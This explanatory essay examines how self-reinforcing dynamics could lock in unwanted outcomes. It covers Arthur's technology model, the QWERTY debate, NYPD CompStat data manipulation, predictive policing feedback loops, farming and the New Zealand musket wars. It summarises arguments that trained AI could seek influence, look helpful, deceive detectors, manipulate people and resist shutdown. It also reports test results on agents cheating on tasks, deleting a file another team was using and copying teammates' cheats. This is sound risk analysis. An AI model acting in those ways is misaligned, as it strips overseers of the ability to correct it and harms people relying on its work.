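# How AI-run economies and institutions could lock in outcomes people do not want

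## What lock-in means and where the worry comes from

Lock-in occurs when a state of affairs reinforces itself so strongly that the people affected can no longer change it, even if they want to. Economists adopted the word in the 1980s to explain why some technical standards, such as keyboard layouts and railway gauges, outlive the reasons for them. Researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence have since applied it to a much larger worry, that AI systems may come to run much of business, government and the media. The influence those systems hold, or that a few people hold through them, may then reinforce itself until people who dislike where things are going can no longer change course.

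Lock-in could happen without anyone planning a takeover. A firm hands its pricing to an AI system because profits rise, and a legislator relies on an AI adviser because voters like the advice. Each decision looks reasonable when it is made, and the problem comes from their combined effect.

Whether the combined effect counts as lock-in depends on whether it is a delay, a self-reinforcing trend or a permanent state, which are easy to confuse. A delay in fixing a problem does harm while it lasts but leaves the means of fixing the problem intact. In a self-reinforcing trend, each gain makes the next one easier. Such a trend can run for decades and still stop when it meets a limit or an outside force. A permanent state is one that nobody has the means to reverse. Evidence of a delay, even a long one, is only weak evidence of a permanent state.

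Until the middle of the twentieth century, British railways hauled coal in small, antiquated wagons, most of which belonged to collieries and other private owners. In the encyclopedia article *Path Dependence*, Puffert reports an estimate that modern wagons would have cut the railways' operating costs by about 56 percent. But no railway could get much of that saving until a large share of the old wagons had gone, and the law obliged the railways either to carry them or to compensate their owners. An observer in 1930 might well have called the arrangement permanent. Parliament still had the power to change it, and after the Second World War the government nationalised both the railways and the collieries and the old wagons were soon replaced. Legislatures might themselves come to depend on AI, so it's less clear who could step in if an AI-run economy got stuck in a similar way.

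### Arthur's model of two technologies

The standard model of self-reinforcement comes from the economist W. Brian Arthur, who set it out in a working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), and published it in the *Economic Journal* in 1989. In the model, two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. People arrive one at a time, in random order, and each picks one and keeps it. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Both technologies become more useful as more people take them up, because engineers learn from use or because users gain from having the same equipment as others.

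In the numerical version that Puffert gives, a person who prefers A gets a payoff of 10 from A, plus 0.1 for each earlier user of A. The same person gets 8 from B, plus 0.1 for each earlier user of B. For people who prefer B the 10 and the 8 change places. Write n_A and n_B for the numbers of earlier users. A person who prefers A will nevertheless choose B when

8 + 0.1 n_B > 10 + 0.1 n_A, that is, when n_B − n_A > 20.

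With 50 people already using A, the choice of the next person who prefers A runs like this:

| Earlier users of B | Payoff from A | Payoff from B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 15 | 13 | A |
| 60 | 15 | 14 | A |
| 70 | 15 | 15 | tie |
| 80 | 15 | 16 | B |

Once B leads by more than 20 users, every newcomer chooses B, even those who prefer A. Each one adds to B's lead, which gives the next newcomer more reason to choose B. The same happens in reverse if A gets more than 20 ahead.

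Until one side gets that far, the lead moves up or down by one with each arrival, like the fortune of a gambler who bets on coin tosses. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, a mathematical appendix on the model, treats the two thresholds as absorbing barriers, which means that once the lead reaches either one, it never comes back. Suppose anyone who faces an exact tie follows their own taste, so the barriers stand at a lead of 21 either way. The gambler's-ruin formula then gives A a probability of (21 + x)/42 of taking the whole market when it leads by x. From an even start, that probability is one half, and the contest is over after an average of 21 × 21 = 441 arrivals. A chance lead of 10 raises the probability to 31/42, or about 74 percent. None of these figures depends on the quality of A or B.

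Arthur drew several consequences from this. Nobody can predict the winner from people's tastes and the payoffs alone, because the order of arrival decides it. Early accidents have lasting effects. If the technologies instead became less attractive with use, those accidents would average out and the market would settle at about half and half. Small subsidies also stop working as the lead grows. When B leads by 30, a person who prefers A gains 1 by choosing B anyway, so a subsidy slightly above 1 would persuade that person to choose A. When B leads by 100, the subsidy has to exceed 8.

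So far, B's victory disappoints only the people who preferred A. Arthur also considered a version in which everyone has the same tastes and the result is plainly bad. In that version, A is worth 10 at the start and 0.1 more with each user who adopts it, while B is worth only 4 at the start but 0.3 more with each user. The first person chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the next, and everyone after that chooses A too. B would have been worth as much as A after 30 users, and after 90 it would have been worth 31 to A's 19. Each person made the best choice available to them, but together those choices left nearly everyone worse off than necessary.

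This result depends on the strong assumptions that nobody looks ahead, adopters can't make deals with each other, and nobody owns B. An owner who knew B's prospects could have sold it below cost to the first 30 users and earned the money back later. Economists later argued at length, using typewriters as their example, about how often real markets lack someone who could do this.

### The keyboard dispute

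The economic historian Paul David opened the debate over QWERTY with *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). It traced the layout to a printer named Sholes, who rearranged the keys of an early machine around 1870 so that its typebars would jam less often. Better machines soon removed the problem, but by then schools were teaching touch typing on QWERTY. Offices bought the machines that trained typists could use, typists learned the layout that offices had, and manufacturers could change their keys far more cheaply than typists could change their habits. David concluded that the industry had settled on "the wrong system", citing US Navy experiments in which retraining typists on the rival Dvorak layout paid for itself within ten days. Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, replied that there was virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior. They showed that the dramatic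 claims for Dvorak rested on dubious experiments, and cited ergonomic studies that put its advantage at two to six percent, too little to repay retraining. Their *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995) developed this reply into a general test, under which a market has made a real error only if a feasible arrangement would have achieved a better outcome, people could have known this, and the gain would have exceeded the cost of getting there. Puffert judges that their case against switching holds up, though they never answered David's account of how typing schools helped QWERTY to win.

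Part of the dispute was over what "lock-in" means. David and Arthur call an inferior outcome locked in when no remedy is available. Liebowitz and Margolis consider such an outcome regrettable in hindsight, but not a failure, if no remedy would be worthwhile. But they do count a harm as a failure if people could feasibly have avoided it earlier, even when no remedy exists today. People who worry about AI lock-in have this kind of harm in mind, because they think correction is fairly easy now and will become prohibitively difficult later. Liebowitz and Margolis doubted that such errors often happen, because people who foresee a loss have a reason to organise against it. So anyone who predicts lock-in needs to explain why foresight or organisation would fail.

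### Part I: getting what you can measure

Most of the later discussion starts from a scenario in *What failure looks like*, a forum post by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019). Christiano wanted to replace the familiar picture of a malicious AI that surprises its creators and overpowers everyone else. He assumed that AI spreads through society over some years and that researchers fail to solve intent alignment, the problem of making an AI system try to do what its operators want. He thought that if progress were much faster, similar problems would arise inside a single laboratory and look more like the familiar picture.

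Part I begins with the example of a voter named Bob. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep whichever work, or build a predictive model of Bob and search for actions that will win his vote. Someone who wants to help Bob figure out whether he *should* vote for Alice can't work this way, because no quick test measures whether they have helped. They need to understand what they are doing and why it should turn out well. Christiano also noted that reducing reported crime is easier to measure than preventing crime, and that raising someone's reported satisfaction with life is easier to measure than helping them live well.

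People and institutions already favour goals they can measure. Machine learning, in which a computer adjusts a program step by step until it scores well on some objective, gives these goals a further advantage because it can search through an enormous number of strategies for any goal that has a score. It offers much less for goals that don't have one. Christiano argued that, over time, human deliberation about the future would matter less and less compared with this kind of optimisation.

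People would try to harness it with proxies, measurable stand-ins for what they care about. The proxies would work well for a time, but eventually pursuing them would no longer serve their purpose. Companies that pursue profit would end up manipulating customers, capturing regulators and stealing. Advisers would manipulate investors into believing they had achieved what they wanted to do with their wealth. Police would create a false sense of security and suppress complaints, and legislators would tell convincing stories about problems they had not solved.

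Christiano expected people to notice and fix flawed proxies for a while. But he argued that as the system grew more complicated, fixing it would become too hard for unaided human reasoning, so people would automate the repair too. The automated repair would need a measurable target of its own, so it would have the same flaw as the proxies it was meant to fix. Eventually, large attempts at reform would meet resistance from the combined effect of millions of systems, each pursuing a simple goal.

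There might never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. Many people would vaguely sense a problem, and populist movements would push for reform without much idea of what to change. A country that slowed its use of AI would fall behind economically and militarily. Educated people would disagree in good faith, because for some time people really would be getting richer, and because the AI systems' goals wouldn't be obviously worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. Human values would end up as one influence on the future among many, and not an especially strong one. Christiano called this "going out with a whimper". Later writers have called this loss of human influence in small steps "gradual disempowerment".

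### Part II: systems that seek influence

Part II argues that training could select for AI systems that want power, which the failure in Part I does not require. Training tries out a vast number of policies, meaning rules that turn what a system observes into what it does, and keeps those that score well. Once some of these policies involve a detailed understanding of the world, a policy that seeks influence for whatever reason will also score well, because scoring well is how a system comes to be used and trusted. That policy and one that only pursues the intended goal can't be told apart by their scores.

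Christiano said he didn't know how often training would produce influence-seeking policies. They could be common, because influence is useful for a great many different goals, whereas the intended goal is a narrow target. On the other hand, training makes small changes to policies that already do well, so it might reach a policy that does roughly the right thing before any influence-seeker is clever enough to compete. He didn't find this very comforting, because if the policy still had an imperfect grasp of its goal, a small step toward influence-seeking could raise its score as much as a small step toward a better grasp. He thought it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default, and possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if developers worked hard to avoid it.

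Removing it would be hard. If people give more responsibility to systems that seem helpful and straightforward, seeming that way becomes the best way to gain influence. Detection works only while the detector understands more than the system it examines. When AI systems outthink people, the detectors have to be AI systems too, and their training is open to the same pressure.

At first the influence-seeking systems would be useful and look harmless. Occasionally one would fail badly. For example, an automated company might run off with the money, or a law enforcement system might resist being switched off. People would understand the general danger but couldn't say how large it was. Christiano noted that if they handled the small failures well, they might never have a medium-sized one that shocked them into doing more.

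The turning point comes when society could no longer recover from a correlated failure, in which many automated systems break down together. Until then, a system that misbehaves loses its position, but after that point it may do better by ignoring its instructions and competing for control of whatever remains. The trigger for such a failure would probably be a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems fail, which pushes others into conditions their training didn't cover. Those fail too, and frightened people make things worse. Christiano called this "going out with a bang". Unlike an ordinary disaster, it would leave behind sophisticated influence-seeking systems that people probably couldn't get rid of.

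He also described a quiet version. In it, armies and bureaucracies become so automated that their leaders control them through complex automated systems. One day a military leader gives an order and nothing happens. The leader tries to respond, but the response depends on the same systems.

The post contains arguments but no data. Commenters complained that it had too little concrete detail, and Christiano wrote that any precise vision of catastrophe was bound to be highly unlikely. The two parts give quite different reasons to expect permanence. In Part II, the outcome would be permanent because people cannot remove the systems that remain. Part I mostly describes a trend. It includes no robot army or extinction, and people keep their votes, their courts and a growing income, so readers asked why they would not fix the problem in time.

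### Clarke's five mechanisms

In *Clarifying "What failure looks like"* (2020), Sam Clarke gave the fullest early account of what could keep people from correcting course, proposing five mechanisms. Clarke had spent about 70 hours on the question, mostly during a summer fellowship at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and labelled the result a best guess.

Competition comes first in his account. A company or government that declines to use AI loses customers or elections to one that does, even if both can see that the proxies are bad. This is a collective action problem, in which each actor gains from a choice that leaves them all worse off if they all make it.

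Regulatory capture means that a regulator or legislature comes to serve the industry it is supposed to restrain. People who profit from the AI systems would lobby against limits on them. Clarke gives the example of Facebook, which spent $17 million lobbying the US government in 2019 while regulators were trying to bring in new rules.

People could also reasonably disagree about whether the new state of affairs is bad at all. Income, health statistics and reported safety would all look excellent, because those are the numbers the systems push up, while a critic could point to little more than a sense that something was missing.

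Dependency is reliance so deep that switching the systems off would do severe harm. Clarke compared it to electricity, which hardly anyone would give up even if somebody proved that using it would make the distant future worse. Deskilling, the loss of human skills that a machine has made unnecessary, deepens this dependency, because a society whose doctors and lawyers are mostly AI systems would close most of its medical and law schools.

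The last mechanism is opposition from the AI systems. They might manipulate people's view of the world so nobody sees a need for change, or they might resist directly, since being switched off or altered would lower their scores. Clarke thought this risk depended heavily on how general the systems were. A narrow police system that had to minimise complaints by the end of each day might give better protection to people who don't complain, but it wouldn't run a long campaign to change public attitudes. A more general system could set reformers against one another or cut funding for research into better AI.

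Clarke held that competition, capture and ambiguity explain why people would keep handing over influence even though some of them could see the danger, and that dependency and opposition could turn a delay in taking back control into a permanent loss of it. His reasoning relies more on opposition than this suggests. After describing the other four mechanisms, including dependency, he raises the objection that people would eventually accept the hardship, retrain and take back control. He replies that the AI systems would oppose them. Without that opposition, dependency would seem to cause a very damaging delay rather than a permanent loss of control. People could reopen medical schools, for example, if they had enough time and people able to teach.

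The mechanisms answer the challenge from the keyboard dispute, at least in theory. Competition and capture hinder organising, and ambiguity hinders foresight. Dependency makes a remedy harder, until it may no longer be worth attempting. Liebowitz and Margolis would then have to say that a society that carries on is making no mistake, or at least that it made its mistake earlier.

Clarke offered climate change as one precedent. Power companies that burned fossil fuels undercut those that did not, five oil companies spent €251 million on lobbying the European Union from 2010 onward, and doubt about the science persisted for a long time. Together these delayed action until some of the damage was irreversible. But that damage is irreversible because of the physics of the climate, as Clarke pointed out, and neither dependency nor opposition by machines made it so. The case therefore supports his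 account of delay but provides little evidence about permanence.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, commenting under Clarke's post, agreed that dependency and opposition were the main reasons to expect lock-in. He was less convinced that people would be unable to see what was happening. Clarke had argued that outsiders can usually find out when a human institution tampers with its own figures, whereas machine learning systems are hard to interpret. Shah answered that such systems are easier to inspect than human brains. He argued that if they replace workers one at a time, the institution should stay about as understandable as it is now, and that by the time AI replaces entire institutions, it is probably too late to prevent failure anyway. Clarke granted that Part I looked more like the replacement of individual workers, but said competition might still push organisations toward new structures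 that suit AI systems and are harder for people to follow. The disagreement matters because ambiguity delays a correction only for as long as people can't tell what is happening.

Clarke was also unsure about speed, since rapid change makes people more likely to notice a problem but less likely to be able to fix it. He did not claim to know how bad the locked-in world would be. The possibilities he considered ranged from a world in which humans slowly die out, as insects do in ours, to one that is much better than the present but falls short of what people could have achieved. He also left open how long such a world would last, which depends on whether AI-run institutions could preserve themselves for far longer than human ones have.

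In 2021 Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett published a survey that asked AI safety and governance researchers about several scenarios for an AI catastrophe, including the two parts of Christiano's story. The researchers disagreed considerably about which scenarios were most likely, and most had little confidence in their own estimates.

Clarke relied on historical precedents to argue that lock-in is plausible as well as possible, but he called this evidence far from decisive. It also has a selection problem, because he picked episodes in which the mechanisms led to lock-in and left for later the search for episodes in which they were present but people still changed course.

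## Police statistics and predictive policing

Reported crime was one of Christiano's examples of a measure that can diverge from what people want. When he wrote, the New York City Police Department had been managing by that measure for 25 years. In 1994 its commissioner, William Bratton, introduced CompStat, short for "compare statistics". At twice-weekly meetings, senior officers reviewed computer maps and recent figures and questioned precinct commanders about crime in their areas. They cared most about index crimes, the serious offences that make up the official crime rate. The department ranked commanders partly on these figures and often moved those who did badly to other posts. One retired officer called CompStat "the big thing" for commanders who wanted to keep their positions or get promoted.

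A commander can lower the crime figure by preventing crimes or by recording fewer of them. Retired officers described the second method to the criminologists John Eterno, a former captain in the department, and Eli Silverman. Supervisors recorded burglaries as criminal trespass. They split a robbery into a larceny and an assault, both misdemeanours, or valued stolen shop goods at the wholesale price so that the theft counted as a lesser offence. Police told victims they had to come to the station house to report a crime. Adrian Schoolcraft, a serving officer, secretly taped supervisors telling whole shifts not to take robbery reports from victims who wouldn't return to the station. An internal investigation later confirmed his allegations.

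### How far the numbers drifted

Clarke used CompStat to illustrate how harmful a proxy can be. Relying on a podcast, he wrote that reported crime in New York was down 80 percent one year, while officers said in interviews that it was down only about 40 percent. Both numbers come from Eterno and Silverman's *Smoking Gun Emerges* (2012), where they mean something different.

The 80 percent is the department's figure for the whole period since 1990. The lower number comes from an e-mail survey in March 2012. Eterno and Silverman wrote to 4,069 retired officers of all ranks, and 1,962 answered. About 60 percent of these lacked confidence in the official figure. Of those doubters, 89 percent thought that crime had fallen, but by less than the department claimed, and on average they put the fall at 42 percent. This is therefore the average guess of roughly half the respondents, and it leaves out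 everyone who believed the official figure. If the guess is right, about 58 index crimes would remain for every 100 in 1990, rather than 20. But few officers can know the total for a whole city, and they are better witnesses to what happened in their own precincts.

In *Police Manipulations of Crime Reporting*, Eterno, Verma and Silverman (2014) sorted 1,770 of the responses by the year the officer retired. The pressures in the table are average scores on a scale from 1 to 10.

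| | Retired 1981–1993 | Retired 1994–2001 | Retired 2002–2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knew of reports changed to improve the figures | 30.3% | 34.5% | 55.5% |
| Pressure to reduce index crime | 4.46 | 5.45 | 6.36 |
| Pressure to downgrade index crimes | 3.77 | 4.16 | 5.63 |
| Pressure to report crime accurately | 5.25 | 5.75 | 5.28 |

Nearly a third of the officers who left before CompStat began knew of altered reports, so CompStat didn't create the practice. The big rise in that share came among officers who retired after 2001. Eterno and colleagues suggest that police were running out of honest ways to lower the numbers by then, since reported crime had already fallen by more than 60 percent, which fits Christiano's account of how proxies fail.

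The researchers also found that each extra point of pressure to downgrade raised the odds that an officer knew of an altered report by 36 percent, after allowing for rank, race, education and year of retirement. This is weaker evidence of cause than it looks, because an officer who watched a supervisor rewrite a report would naturally remember the pressure as strong. The share of reports that were altered also cannot be calculated from the share of officers who knew of one.

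In an earlier survey, 157 of 309 retired senior officers said they were "aware" of altered data, according to the Manhattan Institute's *Compstat and Its Enemies*. The department objected that the question didn't ask about personal experience, so the researchers asked about "personal knowledge" in the 2012 survey. They acknowledge that such knowledge could still come from someone else.

Records that the police don't keep are a better check, but the results are mixed. The criminologist Franklin Zimring compared the NYPD's figures for homicide, robbery, car theft and burglary with insurance claims, health statistics and victim surveys, and found a near-exact correlation, according to the Marron Institute's *Is the NYPD Juking Its Stats?* But Eterno and colleagues cite hospital data in which emergency-room visits for assault rose from 25,181 in 1999 to 47,779 in 2006, while the police reported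 a substantial decline. Both findings could be right, because assault isn't among Zimring's four crimes, and an officer can relabel an assault as harassment much more easily than he can hide a homicide or the theft of an insured car.

Clarke thought it plausible that the pressure on police left cities less safe than they would have been without CompStat, but the surveys can't establish that. Even most of the doubters believed that crime had fallen a good deal, though Eterno and Silverman note that 42 percent is close to the national fall, which would leave little of the drop to attribute to CompStat.

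False figures get harder to give up over time. If a precinct has a steady 1,000 crimes a year but its commander must report 3 percent fewer each year, after ten years it will report 737. A new commander who then records every crime will seem to have caused a 36 percent rise. Outsiders also had trouble checking the real figures. The department refused to show its crime reports to Mark Pomerantz, the former prosecutor who chaired the city's commission on police corruption. He appealed to the mayor without success and resigned in 2005. Meanwhile, CompStat spread. Of 166 American police agencies that answered a survey in 2011, 79 percent were using it.

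### An urn with two districts

Predictive policing can distort crime records even when every officer is honest. The software uses past records to forecast crime and direct patrols. PredPol, the best-known program, borrowed its method from the study of earthquake aftershocks. Each crime raises the expected rate in its area, and the effect fades over time. Residents report some of the incidents the software learns from, and officers discover the rest on patrol, which they can do only in the places they are sent or choose to go.

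Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, modelled predictive policing with an urn. One officer covers two districts, A and B, and the urn holds a ball for each crime on record, red for A and black for B. Every morning the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching district. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn.

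Suppose first that the districts have the same crime rate. The share of red balls still settles in the long run, but at a level that depends on chance. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final split is equally likely. As in Arthur's model of competing technologies, early chance events have lasting effects.

Now suppose that a patrol finds crime 10 percent of the time in A and 11 percent of the time in B. B has 11/21 of the crime, so it should get 52.4 percent of the patrols. But the chance that the next new ball is black depends on what is already in the urn. If a share *b* of the balls is black, that chance is

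0.11*b* / (0.11*b* + 0.10(1 − *b*)).

| Share of patrols sent to B | Share of new records from B |
|---|---|
| 50% | 52.4% |
| 60% | 62.3% |
| 75% | 76.7% |
| 90% | 90.8% |

Whatever B's share of the old records, its share of the new ones is slightly higher, so its overall share keeps rising. Ensign and colleagues proved that it is certain to approach 100 percent.

However, the proof concerns the very long run, and with rates this close the shift is very slow. Starting from 50 balls of each colour and ignoring luck, B needs about 7,100 new records to get from 50 to 60 percent of the patrols. With one officer making one patrol a day, that would take about 185 years. The shift happens faster in a real force, which records far more incidents. It is also faster when the software discards old records or the true rates are further apart.

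Reports from residents greatly weaken the feedback loop, because they arrive whether or not an officer is there. If they count as much as the officer's own discoveries, and residents report crime at the true rates, B ends up with 53.6 percent of the patrols instead of the correct 52.4. With true rates of 10 and 20 percent, B gets 73 percent instead of 67. The reports don't eliminate the error, but they keep it from growing unchecked.

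Ensign and colleagues proposed a simple correction. If the police go to B 90 percent of the time, they should discard the records of 90 percent of the crimes they discover there and 10 percent of those they discover in A. The chance of adding a black ball on a given day is then 0.9 × 0.11 × 0.1, and the chance of adding a red one is 0.1 × 0.10 × 0.9. The ratio between them is 11 to 10, the true ratio of crime, whatever the urn contains. Over time, the new records bring the patrols back to the right split. A department could filter its records in this way without changing the software.

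Ensign and colleagues tested this on data from Oakland, California, using estimates of drug use as the true crime rate. When the district with the most recorded incidents was paired with the district with the second most, it should have received 56.7 percent of the patrols, but in the urn simulation it ended up with all of them. Forecasts from PredPol's own algorithm swung widely from one simulated year to the next. With the correction, both gave the district about the right share. These results come from simulations, not observations of police at work. The simulations assume that officers and residents record crime at its true rate everywhere, and the researchers warn that the correction might fail where they don't.

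### Cities that stopped

Several cities dropped or banned predictive policing programs altogether. Los Angeles, a prominent PredPol customer, dropped the program in April 2020. Its police chief blamed the pandemic's strain on the budget. A year earlier, the department's inspector general had been unable to tell from the data whether the program reduced crime. Santa Cruz, California, one of the first cities to try PredPol, banned predictive policing in June 2020 over concerns about racial bias. PredPol's maker, by then called Geolitica, shut down at the end of 2023.

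Predictive policing continued elsewhere. Amnesty International reported in February 2025 that nearly three-quarters of British police forces had used software to predict where crime would happen. That August, the British government announced plans for an AI-assisted crime map of England and Wales by 2030. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that predict whether someone will commit a crime using only a profile of that person, but the ban doesn't cover forecasts about places.

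The American reversals look easy compared with the ones Clarke worried about. The police had patrolled without the software a few years earlier and still had the officers and maps to do so again. A chief or a council could cancel it with one decision. A city that gave it up lost no customers to a neighbour that kept it. Few people had a reason to defend the software, since nobody could show much benefit. Critics could also test the method because PredPol's developers had published the algorithm.

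The feedback loop can continue without the predictive policing product the cities gave up, because commanders can produce the same feedback by hand when they send patrols to last month's trouble spots. By 2007, four-fifths of police agencies serving at least 250,000 people were already using computers to identify such spots.

In his original post, Clarke used predictive policing as an example of competitive pressure. A police chief who knows that the software treats people of colour unfairly may keep it anyway, because it is cheaper than hiring staff and because the chief's career depends on reported crime. Rohin Shah wasn't sure this was a mistake. He asked whether we would really choose biased people, with more crime and higher costs, over a biased algorithm with less crime and lower costs, even if we had complete power and time to consider the long-term effects. Clarke accepted that the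 algorithm might sometimes be the better choice, but said that adopting it could entrench its use or set a precedent for similar systems, and that this would matter more later, when more capable systems could do more harm.

Shah's comparison holds only if the software reduces crime, which Los Angeles could not establish. The software did not become entrenched in Los Angeles or Santa Cruz, which counts against part of Clarke's reply. His point about precedent is harder to dismiss, because many British forces adopted the same idea.

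### AI agents that chase the score

AI agents can also raise a score without doing the job it is meant to measure, which researchers call reward hacking. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. It includes results for 20 models on 25 scenarios built around ordinary tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8 percent of runs, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8 percent (Faisal, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, 2026). In one case, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

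A newer Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, cheated in 8.0 percent of runs. So the rate varies widely even within one company, and developers can probably lower it, at least on tests like these.

An agent that rarely cheats when working alone may cheat more often once it joins a team. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six leading models. When agents were told that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 33 percent cheated in the first round, before seeing anyone else's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94 percent cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled "rejected", so a supervisor who catches a cheat may also need to keep other agents from seeing it.

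## Farming and the colonisation of New Zealand

Santa Cruz could drop its policing software without losing anything to a city that kept it. Clarke also wanted precedents in which those who hold back lose out to those who don't, and he found two in much older history. One is the spread of farming, which began about 12,000 years ago and, he thought, arguably made life worse on average for thousands of years. The other is the colonisation of New Zealand between 1769 and 1872, when the Māori, its Indigenous people, lost most of their land and much of their influence over the country's future.

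### Why farmers did not go back

Skeletons from many parts of the world show that the first farmers were smaller and sicker than foragers, the economist Samuel Bowles wrote in New Scientist (2011). The farmers lived close to one another and to their animals, so infections may have made them ill even if they had enough to eat. The skeletons alone therefore don't prove that farming was a poor way to get food.

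Bowles's *Cultivation of cereals by the first farmers was not more productive than foraging* (2011) compared how much food farming and foraging yielded per hour of work. It used records of more recent people who foraged or farmed with hand tools. The farmers' hours included time spent processing grain and growing the part of the crop they lost in storage or kept for seed. Farming yielded about 1,041 kilocalories an hour and foraging about 1,662. At those rates, a farmer needed an hour and 55 minutes to obtain 2,000 kilocalories, and a forager needed an hour and 12 minutes.

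The first farmers probably did worse than this, since they had no metal tools and their cereals yielded much less than modern ones. Many ancient foragers also lived on richer land than foragers do today. However, Bowles had data on only a few foraging groups, and the gap fell just short of statistical significance in one of his two tests.

A forager could still gain from a little farming. Suppose a family averages 1,662 kilocalories an hour from foraging but gets only 800 in its worst hours, when it gathers tiny seeds. If it spends those hours planting instead, at 1,041 kilocalories an hour, it gets more food. But once the family farms most of the time, only its best foraging is left, and replacing that with more farming would yield less food. Individual choice therefore explains why foragers kept gardens, but it does not easily explain why whole societies gave up foraging.

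Bowles suggested that farming spread through population growth and war. Farmers moved about less, which made children easier to raise, so the farming population could grow even while its health declined. Farmers' stores and livestock attracted looters, which gave farmers a reason to arm. These larger, better-armed groups then pushed foragers out. In Clarke's version, each community takes up farming for fear of its neighbours, whereas in Bowles's, farming could spread even if no forager chose to take it up. Automated firms could similarly replace firms with human staff, whatever the managers of either thought of the result.

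Farming was hard to leave because it produced more food per hectare than foraging, though less per hour of work. In a hypothetical valley that can feed 100 foragers or 1,000 farmers, any one family might return to foraging, but if all 1,000 people tried it, 900 would have nothing to eat. Neighbours who kept farming would also have enough people to take the valley from them. Clarke added that they would probably have lost some of the skills they needed, but this was a smaller problem because people can relearn skills, whereas there is no painless way to shrink the population to a tenth of its size. Farming is therefore better evidence than Clarke's other cases that dependency can make a change last even if nobody opposes reversing it.

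The trap took a very long time to close. The domestication of rice in China may have taken 5,000 years, and many peoples grew a little food for long periods without coming to rely on it. Researchers also disagree about why farming began. Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger (2001), in *Was Agriculture Impossible during the Pleistocene but Mandatory during the Holocene?*, argued that ice-age climates were too dry and changeable for farming, and that competition between groups made it compulsory in the long run once the climate improved. In 2015 Elizabeth Gallagher and colleagues concluded that farming could emerge even if it produced no more than foraging did, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *How did humans go from foraging to farming?*

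Matranga's *The Ant and the Grasshopper* (2024) casts more doubt on the idea that farming was a loss. It traces farming to climates with strong seasons, where people settled down to store food for the lean months. They accepted less food on average in return for a steadier supply through the year. If that is right, it's less clear that the first farmers would have wanted to go back. They also could not have foreseen how farming would affect their descendants, so Liebowitz and Margolis would not count their choice as an error.

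### One tribe's choice

Pool and Kukutai, in *Taupori Māori*, consider about 100,000 the most realistic estimate of the Māori population when James Cook arrived in 1769. Māori had no guns then, and the first muskets Europeans sold them were often old and of poor quality. In 1807 or 1808 the northern tribe Ngāpuhi took some muskets into battle and lost to Ngāti Whātua, who had only traditional weapons. In 1820 a musket still cost 200 baskets of potatoes or up to 15 pigs, according to Keane's *Musket wars*.

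In 1821 the Ngāpuhi chief Hongi Hika returned from Sydney with hundreds of muskets, and over the next few years he defeated tribes across the north of the country. Ngāpuhi put their captives to work producing goods to trade for more muskets, as Te Papa's *War, migration, and change* recounts, so each victory helped equip them for the next. Other tribes hurried to arm themselves.

The table below uses invented numbers to show one tribe's choice about whether to arm. Each tribe starts with 10 units of food, land and safety. Arming uses up 3 units, mainly in labour. An armed tribe takes 4 units from an unarmed neighbour, while two armed tribes take nothing from each other. The first number in each cell is the tribe's own result, and the second is its neighbour's.

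| | Neighbour buys no muskets | Neighbour buys muskets |
|---|---|---|
| Tribe buys no muskets | 10, 10 | 6, 11 |
| Tribe buys muskets | 11, 6 | 7, 7 |

If its neighbour has no muskets, the tribe raises its result from 10 to 11 by buying them. If the neighbour is armed, buying muskets raises the tribe's result from 6 to 7. The same is true for the neighbour, so both buy muskets and end up with 7 each when they could have kept 10. A promise to stay unarmed won't help unless someone can enforce it, because each side still gains 1 by breaking it.

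The result depends on the price of muskets. If arming cost 5 units instead of 3, buying muskets would leave a tribe with 9 units instead of 10 against an unarmed neighbour, and 5 instead of 6 against an armed one. Neither tribe would buy, so the arms race would never start. Real muskets did get cheaper over time.

It also depends on the two tribes being strangers or enemies. In 1819 two branches of Ngāpuhi, both with access to muskets, fought each other with traditional weapons because they were close kin and wanted to avoid heavy losses.

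Keane estimates that these wars, mostly fought between 1818 and 1840, killed around 20,000 people. The arms race ended when nearly everyone was armed. Tribes with enough muskets no longer had to produce as much for trade, and by about 1830 most groups had settled into uneasy truces. According to the government history site NZHistory, the historian Angela Ballara has objected that Māori custom drove the fighting more than muskets did. If she is right, the table explains why the tribes bought guns but not why they fought.

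More importantly, Clarke links the arms race too directly to the loss of land, as if tribes had sold their land to keep up with armed neighbours. They exchanged some land for goods before 1840, but they bought muskets largely with potatoes, pigs, flax and timber, and the race was mostly over before the British government made its large purchases. The wars contributed to the loss of land less directly, by driving thousands of people from their homes and leaving rival tribes with claims to the same places.

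### The treaty and the land

On 6 February 1840 a British envoy and more than 40 chiefs signed a treaty at Waitangi, and by the end of the year over 500 Māori had signed it. The Waitangi Tribunal's *Signing of te Tiriti* explains that the treaty's two texts differ on the main point. In the English text, the chiefs gave up sovereignty. In the Māori text, they granted the Queen *kawanatanga*, or governance, and she promised to uphold their own authority over their lands. Only 39 chiefs signed a sheet in English. Clarke cites the treaty as a sign that the chiefs expected to benefit from British settlement, but many had agreed to something different from what the British thought they had.

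The English text also gave the Crown, meaning the British and later the colonial government, the sole right to buy Māori land. A chief who disliked the Crown's price could not legally sell to anyone else. Boast reports in *Te tango whenua* that historians have noted the government could therefore buy cheaply, sell to settlers at a higher price and use the profit to bring in more settlers. The new settlers then created demand for further purchases.

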